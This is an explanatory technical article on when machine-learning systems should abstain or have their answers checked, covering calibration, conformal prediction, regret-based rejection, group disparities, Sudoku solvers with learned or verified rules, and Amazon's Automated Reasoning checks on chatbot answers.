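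Many calibration methods leave the order of the confidences unchanged, so they cannot improve selection. Others make it worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all the answers in a range of confidences the same new value, so the system can only choose among them at random.

Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a temperature, is a partial exception. It cannot change how photographs rank by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are three or more. For example, suppose photograph A has raw scores of 2, 0 and −10, and photograph B has 2.8, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, B has the slightly higher top probability (89% against 88%), but at a temperature of 2, A does (73% against 67%).

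| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A (one serious rival class) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Photograph B (two equal rivals) | 0.89 | 0.67 |

B comes before A at T = 1 but after it at T = 2, because a higher temperature increases the share of every rival class and B has more rivals. The effect is usually small, and in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments it left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged.

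Training five networks from different random starting points and averaging their outputs reduced that distance the most. The average can distinguish between photographs to which a single network might give the same confidence, such as one that all five networks label "cat" and another on which they split between "cat" and "dog". This method requires five times as much training and computation as a single network.

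Retraining is not always possible, and *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) evaluates methods that replace only the confidence score of an existing network. Rabanser and Papernot suggest checking whether a better score is available by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model identifies errors better than the first network's own confidence does, the ranking of predictions by confidence could be improved.

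### Networks trained to abstain

An engineer can train the network to abstain instead of adding a threshold afterwards. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes methods that add an extra class. The shelter's network would then have outputs for "cat", "dog" and "abstain", and at test time the system would decline the photographs with the highest "abstain" outputs. Other methods train a separate selector alongside the classifier.

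Networks trained in these ways gave better results than ordinary networks with a threshold. The results improved further when researchers kept the trained networks but ignored the abstention output and ranked images by the ordinary class scores. This improved results by a significant margin at every coverage and on every dataset in the comparison. The special training had evidently helped by producing a better classifier, whose class scores predicted errors better than its abstention output did.

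Comparing a specially trained network with an ordinary one tests the classifier and the selection method at once. Finding out which one caused an improvement requires holding the network fixed and changing only the score.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction instead guarantees how often the set of classes it returns contains the true one. When the evidence is weak, the set includes several classes.

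Suppose the shelter wants sets that contain the right animal at least 90% of the time, and has 99 labelled photographs that the network did not see in training. For each photograph, the staff calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class, so a high number means the network did badly. They take the 90th smallest of these numbers, say 0.7. For a new photograph, the system then includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3 (1 − 0.7). A photograph with 0.95 for "dog" gets the set {dog}, and one with 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat" gets {dog, cat}.

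The 90% guarantee assumes that the 99 old photographs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new photograph's number is then equally likely to take any place among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true class. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets.

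The assumption fails after a shift, such as when the new photographs come from a night camera. Their numbers may then tend to be higher than those of the old photographs, and the sets may contain the true class much less than 90% of the time.

The guarantee is also an average over all photographs. If 80% of them show dogs and the rest show cats, the sets could contain the true class for 96% of the dogs but only 66% of the cats and still reach 90% overall.

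The 90% guarantee also does not limit the error rate among single-class answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, the system returns {dog, cat} for 300 and a single class for 700. With only two classes, {dog, cat} always contains the true class, so if 100 sets miss it, all of them are among the 700. About 14% of the single-class answers would then be wrong, even though 90% of all the sets contained the true class, as guaranteed. If the staff want to limit errors among the answers they act on, Geifman and El-Yaniv's method suits that better.

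### Abstaining where training data is missing

All the thresholds so far treat low confidence the same way whatever its cause. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) propose a rule that abstains only when the uncertainty comes from limited training data. They call this uncertainty epistemic, and they call the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data aleatoric.

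The rule depends on regret, which is the expected loss of the trained predictor minus the expected loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The system abstains when the expected regret for an input exceeds a fixed cost. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, the expected regret for input x is

average over plausible models θ of [ maxᵧ p(y | x, θ) ] − maxᵧ p(y | x, D)

Here D is the training data, and p(y | x, D) is the probability of class y after averaging over all the models still plausible given that data. The first term is how often the ideal predictor would be right, and the second is how often the system's best guess will be right.

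Guessing the next toss of a coin shows the difference. In the last two rows of the table, the coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and nobody has tossed it yet.

| Coin | Ideal predictor is right | Best guess now is right | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always lands on the same, unknown side | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lands on one unknown side 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

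Chow's rule treats the three coins alike because the best guess for each has a probability of 0.5. Under the regret rule, with a penalty of 0.1 for abstaining, the system guesses on the fair coin and abstains on the other two. One toss of the second coin reduces the regret to zero. For the third, two heads in a row raise the probability of heads to about 0.64 and lower the regret to 0.06, so the system now answers, although its expected error rate is still 36%.

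That makes the rule a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid errors. It works better for judging whether a prediction is about as good as predictions of that kind can get. It also responds only to missing training data. When a fact about the case is missing, such as a kitten's date of birth, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric and the system guesses, even if someone could have supplied the fact.

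Franc and Paplham illustrate the rule with a program that predicts a number y from a number x. Nearly all the training inputs lie between −3 and 3, but the noise in y is smallest around x = −8. With a penalty of 1 for abstaining, a predictor based on the true distribution and the classical rule would answer only for x between about −12.7 and −3.3, where the noise is low. A training set of ten examples will almost never include an input in that range. Under the regret rule, the program instead answers near the training examples, where predictions are noisy but close to the best possible.

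In a test on simulated data with a somewhat more complex curve, the regret rule had the lowest regret for every size of training set. This is expected, since the rule is designed to minimise regret and every probability was known. With little data, a threshold on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. For deep networks, averaging over all plausible models is infeasible, so engineers have to approximate it.

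### Measuring regret on real photographs

Nobody can measure true regret on ordinary datasets, because each image has only one label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which several people labelled each image, and treats the shares of their votes as the true probabilities. One of them, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. If 40 people out of 50 label a photograph "cat" and 10 label it "dog", the best possible answer is "cat", with an error rate of 20%. A network that answers "dog" has an error rate of 80% and so a regret of 0.6.

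Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty by how well they identified regret, mainly using the logarithmic loss. They then ranked the same methods on other common tests and compared the rankings using a correlation, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Test compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | Median of a second group of image datasets |
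|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Choosing which images to label next | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 |

A method that is good at detecting unfamiliar images can be poor at identifying regret. Detection depends only on how common an image is in each of two collections, whereas regret depends on how far the network's answer falls short of the best one. For example, a network may correctly classify an unusual photograph of a cat.

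The close agreement with selective prediction suggests that the regret rule would often make little practical difference. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the true risk, and ranking the photographs by regret or by true risk gave almost the same order. The rankings differed more on a few datasets, mostly when the networks learned from the full set of votes and most of the remaining error came from disagreement among people. Under those conditions, the agreement between the rankings fell to 0.25 on one dataset of tree photographs.

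Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether regret is a good guide to which images are worth labelling. On most of the datasets, choosing images by their true regret did about as well as random choice or worse. On a dataset of faces, it beat random choice but generally not the standard scores. A new label is useful if it improves predictions for many images, but an image with high regret may be unlike any other. Some of the measured regret also comes from an unsuitable network or imperfect training, which more data might not fix. So an abstention under this rule means that a better predictor could do better on this input, but labelling the input is not necessarily the best way to get that predictor.

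### Unequal abstention

A threshold can lower the average error rate while raising the rate for one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an insidious failure, because the system seems to improve unless someone checks each group separately. In this invented example, the shelter's network does worse on long-haired animals.

| | Long-haired animals | Other animals | All |
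|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Errors without a threshold | 20 (20%) | 45 (5%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| Photographs answered with a threshold | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Errors among those answers | 16 (26.7%) | 9 (1.1%) | 25 (2.8%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but for long-haired animals it rises from 20% to 26.7%. The classifier abstains on 40 of this group's 100 photographs, and 36 of those abstentions are needless because its answers would have been right. Wrong answers in this group tend to have higher confidence than right ones, so a higher threshold removes mostly right answers. The group's coverage is also lower, at 60% compared with 93% for the others.

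A guarantee on the overall selective risk would not prevent this, since it limits only the last column. Staff could choose a threshold and calculate a bound for each group, but small groups provide little evidence. Even if the system had made no errors on 60 long-haired animals at a threshold fixed in advance, the shelter could promise only that the error rate was below about 5%, at 95% confidence.

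The 2020 paper found that selective classification can still work well when the network is equally accurate on every group before any abstention. This suggests improving the classifier for the weaker group before adding the threshold. The paper looked only at accuracy among the answered cases and left the harm from abstention and unequal coverage to later work. That harm could be considerable if a declined case means a long wait for a human decision. A provider could also feign uncertainty to turn away people it doesn't want to serve, and researchers have proposed audits to detect this.

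## Sudoku solvers that learn the rules and solvers that check them

Programs can test every rule of Sudoku exactly, but few rules about photographs. In the standard puzzle, every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Some networks learn these rules from solved examples, while engineers give other systems the rules to check every answer against.

### One solution, none or several

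A 4×4 Sudoku works the same way with the digits 1 to 4 and four 2×2 boxes. This one has four clues, the digits printed at the start:

| Row | Clues | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 · · · | 1 2 4 3 |
| 2 | · · 2 · | 3 4 2 1 |
| 3 | · 3 · · | 4 3 1 2 |
| 4 | · · · 4 | 2 1 3 4 |

A solver can find the solution by elimination. Row 1 is missing a 2, and the top right box already has one, so the 2 goes in the second cell. Row 2 is missing a 1, and the top left box already has one, so the 1 goes in the last cell. The other cells follow in the same way. The solver never has a choice, so this is the only solution. In harder puzzles, it has to try a digit and go back if that leads to a contradiction. After finding a solution, it can add a rule that forbids that exact grid and search again.

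If the last clue is a 1 instead of a 4, the puzzle has no solution, even though no digit appears twice in any row, column or box. A 1 can't go anywhere in row 2. The row's first two cells share a box with the 1 at the top left, its third cell holds the 2, and its last cell shares a column with the new 1. The solver can return "constraint violated" and give this argument as proof.

If the last clue is missing, three grids satisfy all the rules, with a 2, 3 or 4 in the bottom right corner. The solver can then return "insufficient data", meaning that a fact about this puzzle is missing.

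A network trained to fill in grids normally has no output for the second and third verdicts, and its training data don't contain them either. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) represents every puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme, a large collection of hard puzzles, by its unique solution. The 4×4 picture puzzles in *Neural Decision-Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (2026) also have exactly one solution each. Such a network would still fill all sixteen cells of the contradictory puzzle, and would have to break a rule or change a clue to do so. For the puzzle with three clues, it would return one grid with no indication that others fit.

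The network's confidence could still serve as a warning. For the puzzle with three clues, an ideal network would give 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each in the empty corner, and it could be set to abstain when no digit's probability reaches a threshold. A network that picks the most likely digit in each cell may return an invalid grid. The most likely digits in the other cells are those of the original solution, so only a 4 fits in the corner, and breaking the tie with a 2 or a 3 would violate a rule.

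### Learning the rules from examples

*SATNet* (2019) describes a network layer that learns logical rules from solved puzzles. It represents each cell by nine yes-or-no variables, one for each digit. Its weights work like a list of up to 600 logical clauses, and for each puzzle the layer looks for values of the unknown variables that best satisfy them. Training needs to adjust the weights in small steps, which an exact search would not allow, so the layer replaces each yes or no with the direction of a vector, solves that easier problem, and rounds the result. It keeps the clues fixed and returns a guess for every other cell.

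After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. A conventional image-style network solved 72.6% of its training puzzles but only 0.04% of the new ones. SATNet's accuracy stayed at 98.3% when the order of the variables was scrambled to hide the grid's layout, which is good evidence that it had learned relationships between variables rather than visual patterns. The figure may be hard to reproduce, though, since *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (2023) reports 88.3% on the same dataset.

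Learning the rules from these puzzles did not prepare SATNet for harder ones. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses results on puzzles with fewer clues as its main evidence against relying on networks alone. The table adds two other networks from the original papers. RRN passes messages between cells, and IRED improves a candidate grid step by step.

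| Network | Solved, 31–42 clues | Solved, 17–34 clues |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| RRN | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| AKOrN | 100% | 89.5% |

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024), which introduced IRED, reports SATNet's 3.2%. Kong and colleagues describe the comparison as changing only the number of clues. But the harder puzzles come from a different dataset, so they may also differ from the training puzzles in other ways. Both sets follow the same rules, so a network that had completely learned the rules would have solved both.

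AKOrN, the best of the four, comes from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024). Its units are vectors that rotate and pull on one another over many rounds, somewhat like metronomes falling into step. The researchers trained it with 16 rounds. Running more rounds on the harder puzzles raised accuracy from 17% to 52%. To reach 89.5%, they ran 128 rounds from each of 4,096 random starting points, a total of 524,288 rounds per puzzle, and kept the grid with the lowest "energy", a quantity that the rounds tend to reduce.

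In the AKOrN results, grids with low energy tended to be correct, and choosing by energy raised accuracy where a majority vote did not. Kong and colleagues' claim that extra computation of this kind offers "no mechanism to distinguish correct from incorrect outputs" is therefore too strong. Energy can rank answers, which is what selective prediction needs, but it can't prove that a particular grid is correct. IRED also computes an energy, and it sometimes gave an invalid grid a lower energy than the true solution. Checking the rows, columns and boxes would have immediately shown that the grid was invalid.

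### Writing the rules down

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) uses a neural network only to read the puzzle. The network takes a picture of a Sudoku and gives each of the 81 cells a probability for "empty" and for each digit. A solver then fills the grid using rules the researchers wrote. To handle the variant in which the diagonals also can't repeat a digit, they added two lines of rules and kept the same network.

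The rules also help the system read the board. If the network's most likely reading puts two 3s in the same row, the system can choose a less likely reading that doesn't. The table shows how often the system read the whole board correctly.

| Training pictures | Network alone | Reading must obey the rules | Reading must also have a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
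| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of puzzles solved was the same as in the last column, because the solver makes no mistakes once the digits are right. Kong and colleagues correctly report that NeurASP reached 100% with 25 training pictures. They contrast this with the 216,000 puzzles used to train RRN, which also had to learn the rules. They accept that the two systems had different tasks, but reply that they meant to show that writing down the rules makes learning easier. That is a fair argument for writing down known rules, but it doesn't help when nobody can state the rules.

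Misreadings are more common when the digits are handwritten or the network is weaker. In *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (2020), a network identified 94.75% of individual digits correctly, but passing its readings straight to a solver gave the right solution for only 14.67% of puzzles. With about 36 clues per puzzle, and if errors were independent, the chance of reading every clue correctly would be 0.9475³⁶, or roughly 14%. Choosing the most likely reading that obeys the rules helped, and requiring exactly one solution helped further. These methods took almost 100 times as long.

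SATNet can also be attached to a digit reader, and the original paper reports that the combination solved 63.2% of Sudoku puzzles presented as pictures of digits. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and Lipson, 2023) found that the success rate fell to 0% without labels identifying the digit in each picture.

### Propose, verify and fall back

Kong and colleagues propose a design in which a network may suggest answers but can't return one unchecked:

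1. The network proposes a filled grid.
2. A verifier checks the grid against the constraints, and the system returns it if it passes.
3. If it fails, the verifier lists the violations, such as two 5s in row 3, and the system adds the list to the network's input.
4. The network tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. If every attempt fails, a conventional solver finds a solution or proves that none exists.

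Anything this system returns is provably either a solution that satisfies the constraints or a proof that no solution exists. The loop can exit only through the verifier or the solver, so this guarantee holds however bad the network is.

Verification assumes that the list of constraints is complete. The example verifier in the paper's appendix checks rows, columns and boxes, but not whether the grid still contains the clues. A network that returned the same valid grid for every puzzle would therefore always pass. For the contradictory 4×4 puzzle, this verifier would accept a grid with a 4 where the clue is 1. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) counts a grid as correct only if it also preserves the clues. That test is easy to add, but without it the program can certify wrong answers even when the proof is valid.

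The loop also cannot report that a puzzle has more than one solution. Without its last clue, the 4×4 puzzle has three possible grids, and any of them passes at step 2. Checking one grid is quick, but ruling out a second solution generally takes a search. A system that must report insufficient data would therefore have to call the solver even when the first proposal passes, which removes much of the benefit of checking a proposal first.

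In Sudoku, a neural network is useful for reading pictures of puzzles but not for solving them. Kong and colleagues estimate that a network takes about 10 milliseconds to propose a grid and that a verifier checks it in less than a microsecond. They report that Tdoku, a conventional solver, takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, so it would finish more than 200 times faster than the network could propose its first grid.

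The design makes more sense for problems that take a long time to solve exactly. One of the paper's examples is planning a route through 100 stops, each with a permitted arrival time. An ordinary network broke a constraint on 38.22% of the routes, compared with 0.03% for a method that refined its routes in up to ten steps.

### A misread clue

The guarantee applies to the clues the system receives, which may differ from the clues on the page. For example, a network might read the 4×4 puzzle from a photograph in which the 4 at the bottom right is smudged.

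| The network reads the 4 as | Number of solutions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The solver reports a contradiction |
| Blank | 3 | The solver reports insufficient data, if it looks for a second solution |
| 2 | 1 | The verifier certifies a wrong grid |
| 3 | 1 | The verifier certifies a wrong grid |

When the wrong clue is a 1, the solver detects the error and can help locate it. The two 1s and the 2 are enough to produce the contradiction, so the solver can return those three clues and leave out the 3. If only one clue is wrong, it must be among those three, because correct clues cannot contradict one another. A person taking over would then have to compare three cells with the photograph. On a 9×9 board with 30 clues, such a short list could save considerable work.

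With a 2, the solver finds this grid:

| Row | Printed puzzle | Misread puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 4 3 | 1 2 4 3 |
| 2 | 3 4 2 1 | 3 4 2 1 |
| 3 | 4 3 1 2 | 2 3 1 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 3 4 | 4 1 3 2 |

The grid on the right is the only one that satisfies every rule and keeps every clue as the network read it. A perfect verifier would certify it, even one that also tested for a second solution. But the network misread a clue, so the grid solves a different puzzle from the one given, and three of its other digits are also wrong.

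There are twelve ways to misread one of the four clues as another digit. Four leave the puzzle without a solution, and the other eight lead the solver to certify a wrong grid. With more clues, the solver would catch a larger share of misreadings. A clue is redundant if the others already determine the solution, and misreading a redundant clue always produces a contradiction. A 9×9 puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, so in a puzzle with exactly 17, none is redundant. Sparse puzzles, which are hard for networks to solve, therefore also give a solver less chance of noticing a misread clue.

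Kong and colleagues describe the verifier's signal as "perfectly calibrated by construction". Provided the verifier has no bugs, this is true of the statement "the grid satisfies the listed constraints", but not of "this is the answer to the printed puzzle", which is what a user would normally take "valid" to mean. Any grid NeurASP's solver returns satisfies the rules, yet with 15 training pictures the system solved 71% of the boards. Treating "valid" as a confidence of 1 would give an expected calibration error of 29%, well above that of the overconfident ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested. With 25 pictures the error would be zero, but only because the network read every test board correctly.

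The 29% results partly from using the rules to correct the reading. A contradiction in the first reading is a reason to abstain, but NeurASP responds by choosing another reading, so the final grid always looks consistent. With 15 training pictures, this correction raised the share of boards read correctly from 15% to 71%. Abstaining whenever the first reading did not have exactly one solution would have given up all of that gain. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a wrong grid would do, as in Chow's rule. A system could also correct the reading and show the user which digits it changed.

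### Larger and better networks

Kong and colleagues think the strongest of several objections is that scale will solve the problem. Networks have overtaken hand-built methods in many fields, so a large enough network might learn to obey constraints without a verifier.

Part of their reply is that GPT-5 solved only 33% of the puzzles in *Sudoku-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 Sudoku variants with extra rules. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what language models can do in late 2026. The benchmark is also meant to test creative insight. A model could fail because it never worked out how to start a puzzle, which is a different weakness from returning invalid grids with high confidence.

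Specialised networks have improved quickly. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) lists three results on the 422,786 test puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme, all from networks trained on 1,000 puzzles. Two networks from 2025 solved 55.0% and 87.4%, and one from 2026 solved 98.75%. These networks are recurrent, meaning they apply the same layers repeatedly, and their improvement did not come from size. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), two recurrent transformers solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles, while networks without recurrence solved almost none. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports 86.6% for its recursive network with one attempt and 96.1% with many parallel attempts. It lists 0% for several large language models, including DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights, though those scores come from earlier papers.

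Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system would refute them if its violation rate were below 1% on a preregistered benchmark with distribution shift. A score of 98.75% leaves 1.25% of puzzles unsolved, and the training puzzles come from the same public release as the test puzzles. This falls slightly short of the criterion, and another network could plausibly meet it soon. Larger grids look more difficult. The network in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) solved 93.73% of 9×9 puzzles but none of the 16×16 or 25×25 ones. A conventional solver can apply the same rules to a grid of any size, although the search may take much longer.

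The paper also cites a theorem that every learned model gives wrong outputs for some inputs, but the theorem doesn't rule out an error rate below 1%.

Its economic argument is much better. A network with 98.75% accuracy would still fail on about 5,300 of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. Since the clues are typed and each puzzle has one solution, a verifier that also checks the clues would identify every wrong grid, taking less than a microsecond for each. A better network would need the fallback solver less often, but the check would still be worth running. This argument would hold even if a network passed the 1% test, so Kong and colleagues were arguably wrong to base their position on that number.

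### Solvers as optional tools

A language model that can use a Sudoku solver doesn't need to solve the puzzle itself and mainly has to copy the clues correctly. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, without tools. The model solved every 4×4 puzzle but only 21.67% of the 9×9 ones.

Kong and colleagues agree that this is a form of the integration they want, but object to leaving the decision to the model. Citing a 2024 paper, they say the model may answer without calling the solver, state the problem wrongly, or ignore the solver's result. They don't say how often these failures happen, and current models may be more reliable.

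Making the check compulsory keeps the first and third failures from producing an unchecked answer, but it doesn't prevent the second. If the model writes 2 where the puzzle has a 4, the solver will work correctly on the wrong puzzle. Checks on chatbot answers have the same weakness when a program must first translate a sentence into logic.

### Rules that most errors obey

Real constraints are often incomplete or have exceptions. Kong and colleagues argue that a system can still enforce the rules it has and leave the rest to a network, and they call this partial certification "strictly better than zero certification". In drug design, for example, a program can check that each atom has a possible number of bonds while a network estimates toxicity. If a rule is a preference, a solver can calculate a penalty for breaking it instead of rejecting the answer.

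How much checking rules helps depends on how many errors break a rule. *TorchQL* (Naik, Stein and colleagues, 2024) measured this for OneFormer, an object-detection network, on 15,000 frames of street video. The rule was that an object detected in the centre of one frame and again in the next should also be detected in the third. The network broke this rule for 6,264 objects.

People had labelled only 500 of the frames. The rule flagged 113 of these, and the network had missed an object in 71 of them (63%). The other 42 were false alarms, which can happen when something blocks the camera's view. The labelled frames contained 1,388 mispredicted objects, so the rule found about 5% of them. A second rule flagged vehicles that appeared to move implausibly fast, for instance because the box around one had suddenly changed size. It was right about all 36 labelled frames it flagged, but found only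 2.6% of the errors.

Both rules compare the network's outputs with one another. If the network misses a pedestrian in all three frames, its outputs are consistent and break neither rule. As with the constraints on flight data, passing the check is weak evidence that the prediction is right. The violations are still worth investigating. In one, the network lost track of a van parked close to the camera car, which could cause a crash if a self-driving car relied on the network.

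Naik and colleagues had more success with hospital records in which a network had filled in missing measurements. Seven rules about how smoothly a patient's values should change caught about 40% of the network's errors, but the cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary. For one patient, the true value was 38.95. A rule rejected the network's estimate of 38.98 but would have accepted 38.92, which is equally far from the true value.

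An engineer can also build a rule into the network so that no output needs checking. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) uses a solver during training to choose last-layer weights that make the rule hold for every input within set bounds, while ordinary training adjusts the earlier layers. Unlike a penalty for violations in the training data, this gives a guarantee for new inputs too, but only within the bounds, which usually come from the smallest and largest values in the training data.

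One example rule is that a moving vehicle must stop if an object comes in front of it. A network trained this way would obey the rule whenever its input contained the object. If a faulty detector left the object out, the rule would not apply, and the network could keep the vehicle moving without violating it.

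## Amazon's logic checks on chatbot answers

Before a solver can check a chatbot's answer, another program must translate the answer into logic, just as a network must read the digits in a picture of a Sudoku before a solver can solve it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a system called Automated Reasoning checks that does both steps. It compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules on matters such as refunds, loans or parental leave. The system is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models, and became generally available in August 2025. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

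According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the system only returns findings and doesn't block anything, so the application that uses it has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

### A leave policy in logic

A company starts by uploading a document, such as a staff handbook. Language models extract a set of variables and rules from it, which the company can then review and correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses parental leave as an example, with three variables:

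- isFullTime, which is true or false
- tenureMonths, the number of complete months the employee has worked there
- eligibleForParentalLeave, which is true or false

The first rule is that if isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is greater than 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave is true. Logically, this leaves open whether employees with less service are eligible, though most people would take it to exclude them. To settle this, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* adds a second rule that if isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is 12 or less, then eligibleForParentalLeave is false.

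Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether she can take parental leave, and the chatbot answers yes. Language models translate this exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). The solver looks for a case that fits the rules and the premises but makes the claim false. No such case exists, because the first rule makes every full-time employee with 18 months' service eligible, so the solver returns the finding "valid".

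Changing the question or the answer changes the finding:

| The employee's message | The chatbot's answer | Result of the solver's search | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | The claim can't be false | Valid |
| Full-time, 3 months | Eligible | The claim can't be true | Invalid |
| Full-time, 3 months | Not eligible | The claim can't be false | Valid |
| Full-time, no length of service given | Eligible | True at 24 months, false at 3 | Satisfiable |
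| Full-time and also part-time | Eligible | No case fits the premises | Impossible |
| How do I cook pasta? | Boil it for ten minutes | Nothing to test | No translations |

AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives an example policy under which employees with at least a year of service get leave. It lists the claim that someone with three months' service is eligible as "invalid". That result is correct only if the language models also extracted the unstated rule that nobody else gets leave. Without that rule, the claim would be "satisfiable".

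### The seven findings

| Finding | Definition | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises force the claim to be true | A proof of the claim |
| Invalid | The rules and premises force the claim to be false | A violation of the rules |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false under the rules and premises | Usually, missing facts about the case |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules contradict each other | A contradiction in the text or the policy |
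| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the language models agree on a translation | Unclear wording, overlapping variables or a limit of the translators |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the system's processing capacity | A limit of the checker |
| No translations | The policy's variables can't express some or all of the text | An irrelevant text or an incomplete policy |

The solver has to test for "impossible" before "valid" and "invalid", because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Otherwise, if the premises said an employee was both full-time and part-time, the solver could prove both that she is eligible and that she isn't.

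"Satisfiable" is the finding closest to a report of insufficient data, meaning that a fact about the case is missing. It comes with two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Unlike a confidence score of 0.5, these scenarios show which fact is missing. In the leave example they differ in the length of service, so the application can ask the employee about that.

The missing information can also be a choice, such as whether to pay with credits. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), which describes the method, Amazon researchers Bayless, Buliani and colleagues give the example of a senior with $35.40 who asks whether she can visit a park in the low season. The chatbot answers that this is not enough. The senior price is $35.75 including tax, but visitors can also buy credits worth $1 each for $0.60. Using credits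 lowers the senior discount from 40% to 25%, but with 15 credits the total is $35.34, so she has enough.

The solver found this cheaper route. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, missed it when asked to judge the chatbot's answer, and both called the answer valid. But the solver returned "satisfiable", because the exchange didn't specify how many credits the visitor would buy. The chatbot's answer was wrong, since she had asked whether she could get in, and she could.

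An answer with several claims gets several findings. AWS takes the worst as the overall result, ranking them from worst to best as translation ambiguous, impossible, invalid, satisfiable and valid. If the solver finds one claim invalid and the translations of another differ, the overall result is "translation ambiguous". An application that reads only this result might ask the user to rephrase the question and miss a proven violation.

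### The translation threshold

The system has several language models translate the same exchange independently. Its confidence score for a translation is the share of models that support it. A solver compares the translations, so "more than 12 months" and "not 12 months or less" count as the same translation even though their formulas differ. The company sets a threshold, and the system reports "translation ambiguous" when a translation scores below it.

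Suppose an employee has two years of tenure. Two models correctly translate this as tenureMonths = 24, and the third translates it as tenureMonths = 2. If the threshold requires all three to agree, the system abstains and returns the competing translations. If two are enough, it tests the correct translation and reports the disagreement in an additional finding. But if two models had written 2, the system would have tested the wrong translation at the lower threshold.

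A higher threshold therefore prevents some wrong verdicts and turns some correct ones into abstentions. With three models, the score can only be one third, two thirds or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 1.0 have the same effect. AWS recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort. It is usually better to rewrite the description of a variable, for instance by adding that two years should be converted to 24 months, or to merge two variables that mean the same thing.

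### Amazon's own tests

Bayless and colleagues tested the system on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents. The answers often hold only under certain conditions. The researchers used the original answers as correct examples and made incorrect ones by removing conditions, negating claims or merging contradictory conditions. They also included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. The language models extracted the rules from each document, and nobody corrected those rules.

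The main measure was "soundness", the share of all tested answers that the system did not wrongly approve by finding them "valid". The 2025 version of the paper reports a soundness of 99.2% on 349 correct and 173 incorrect examples. The system approved 15.6% of the correct answers.

In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues enlarged the set to 377 correct and 186 incorrect examples and ran each one three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions:

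| Agreement required | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no comparison | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Two of three models | 191 | 14 | 99.2% |
| All three models | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |

Requiring all three models to agree avoided 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct ones, compared with using a single translation. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, this is worthwhile if a wrong approval is more than about nine times as harmful as a needless abstention. That seems plausible for a bank whose chatbot might promise an interest-free loan, but less plausible for a shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours.

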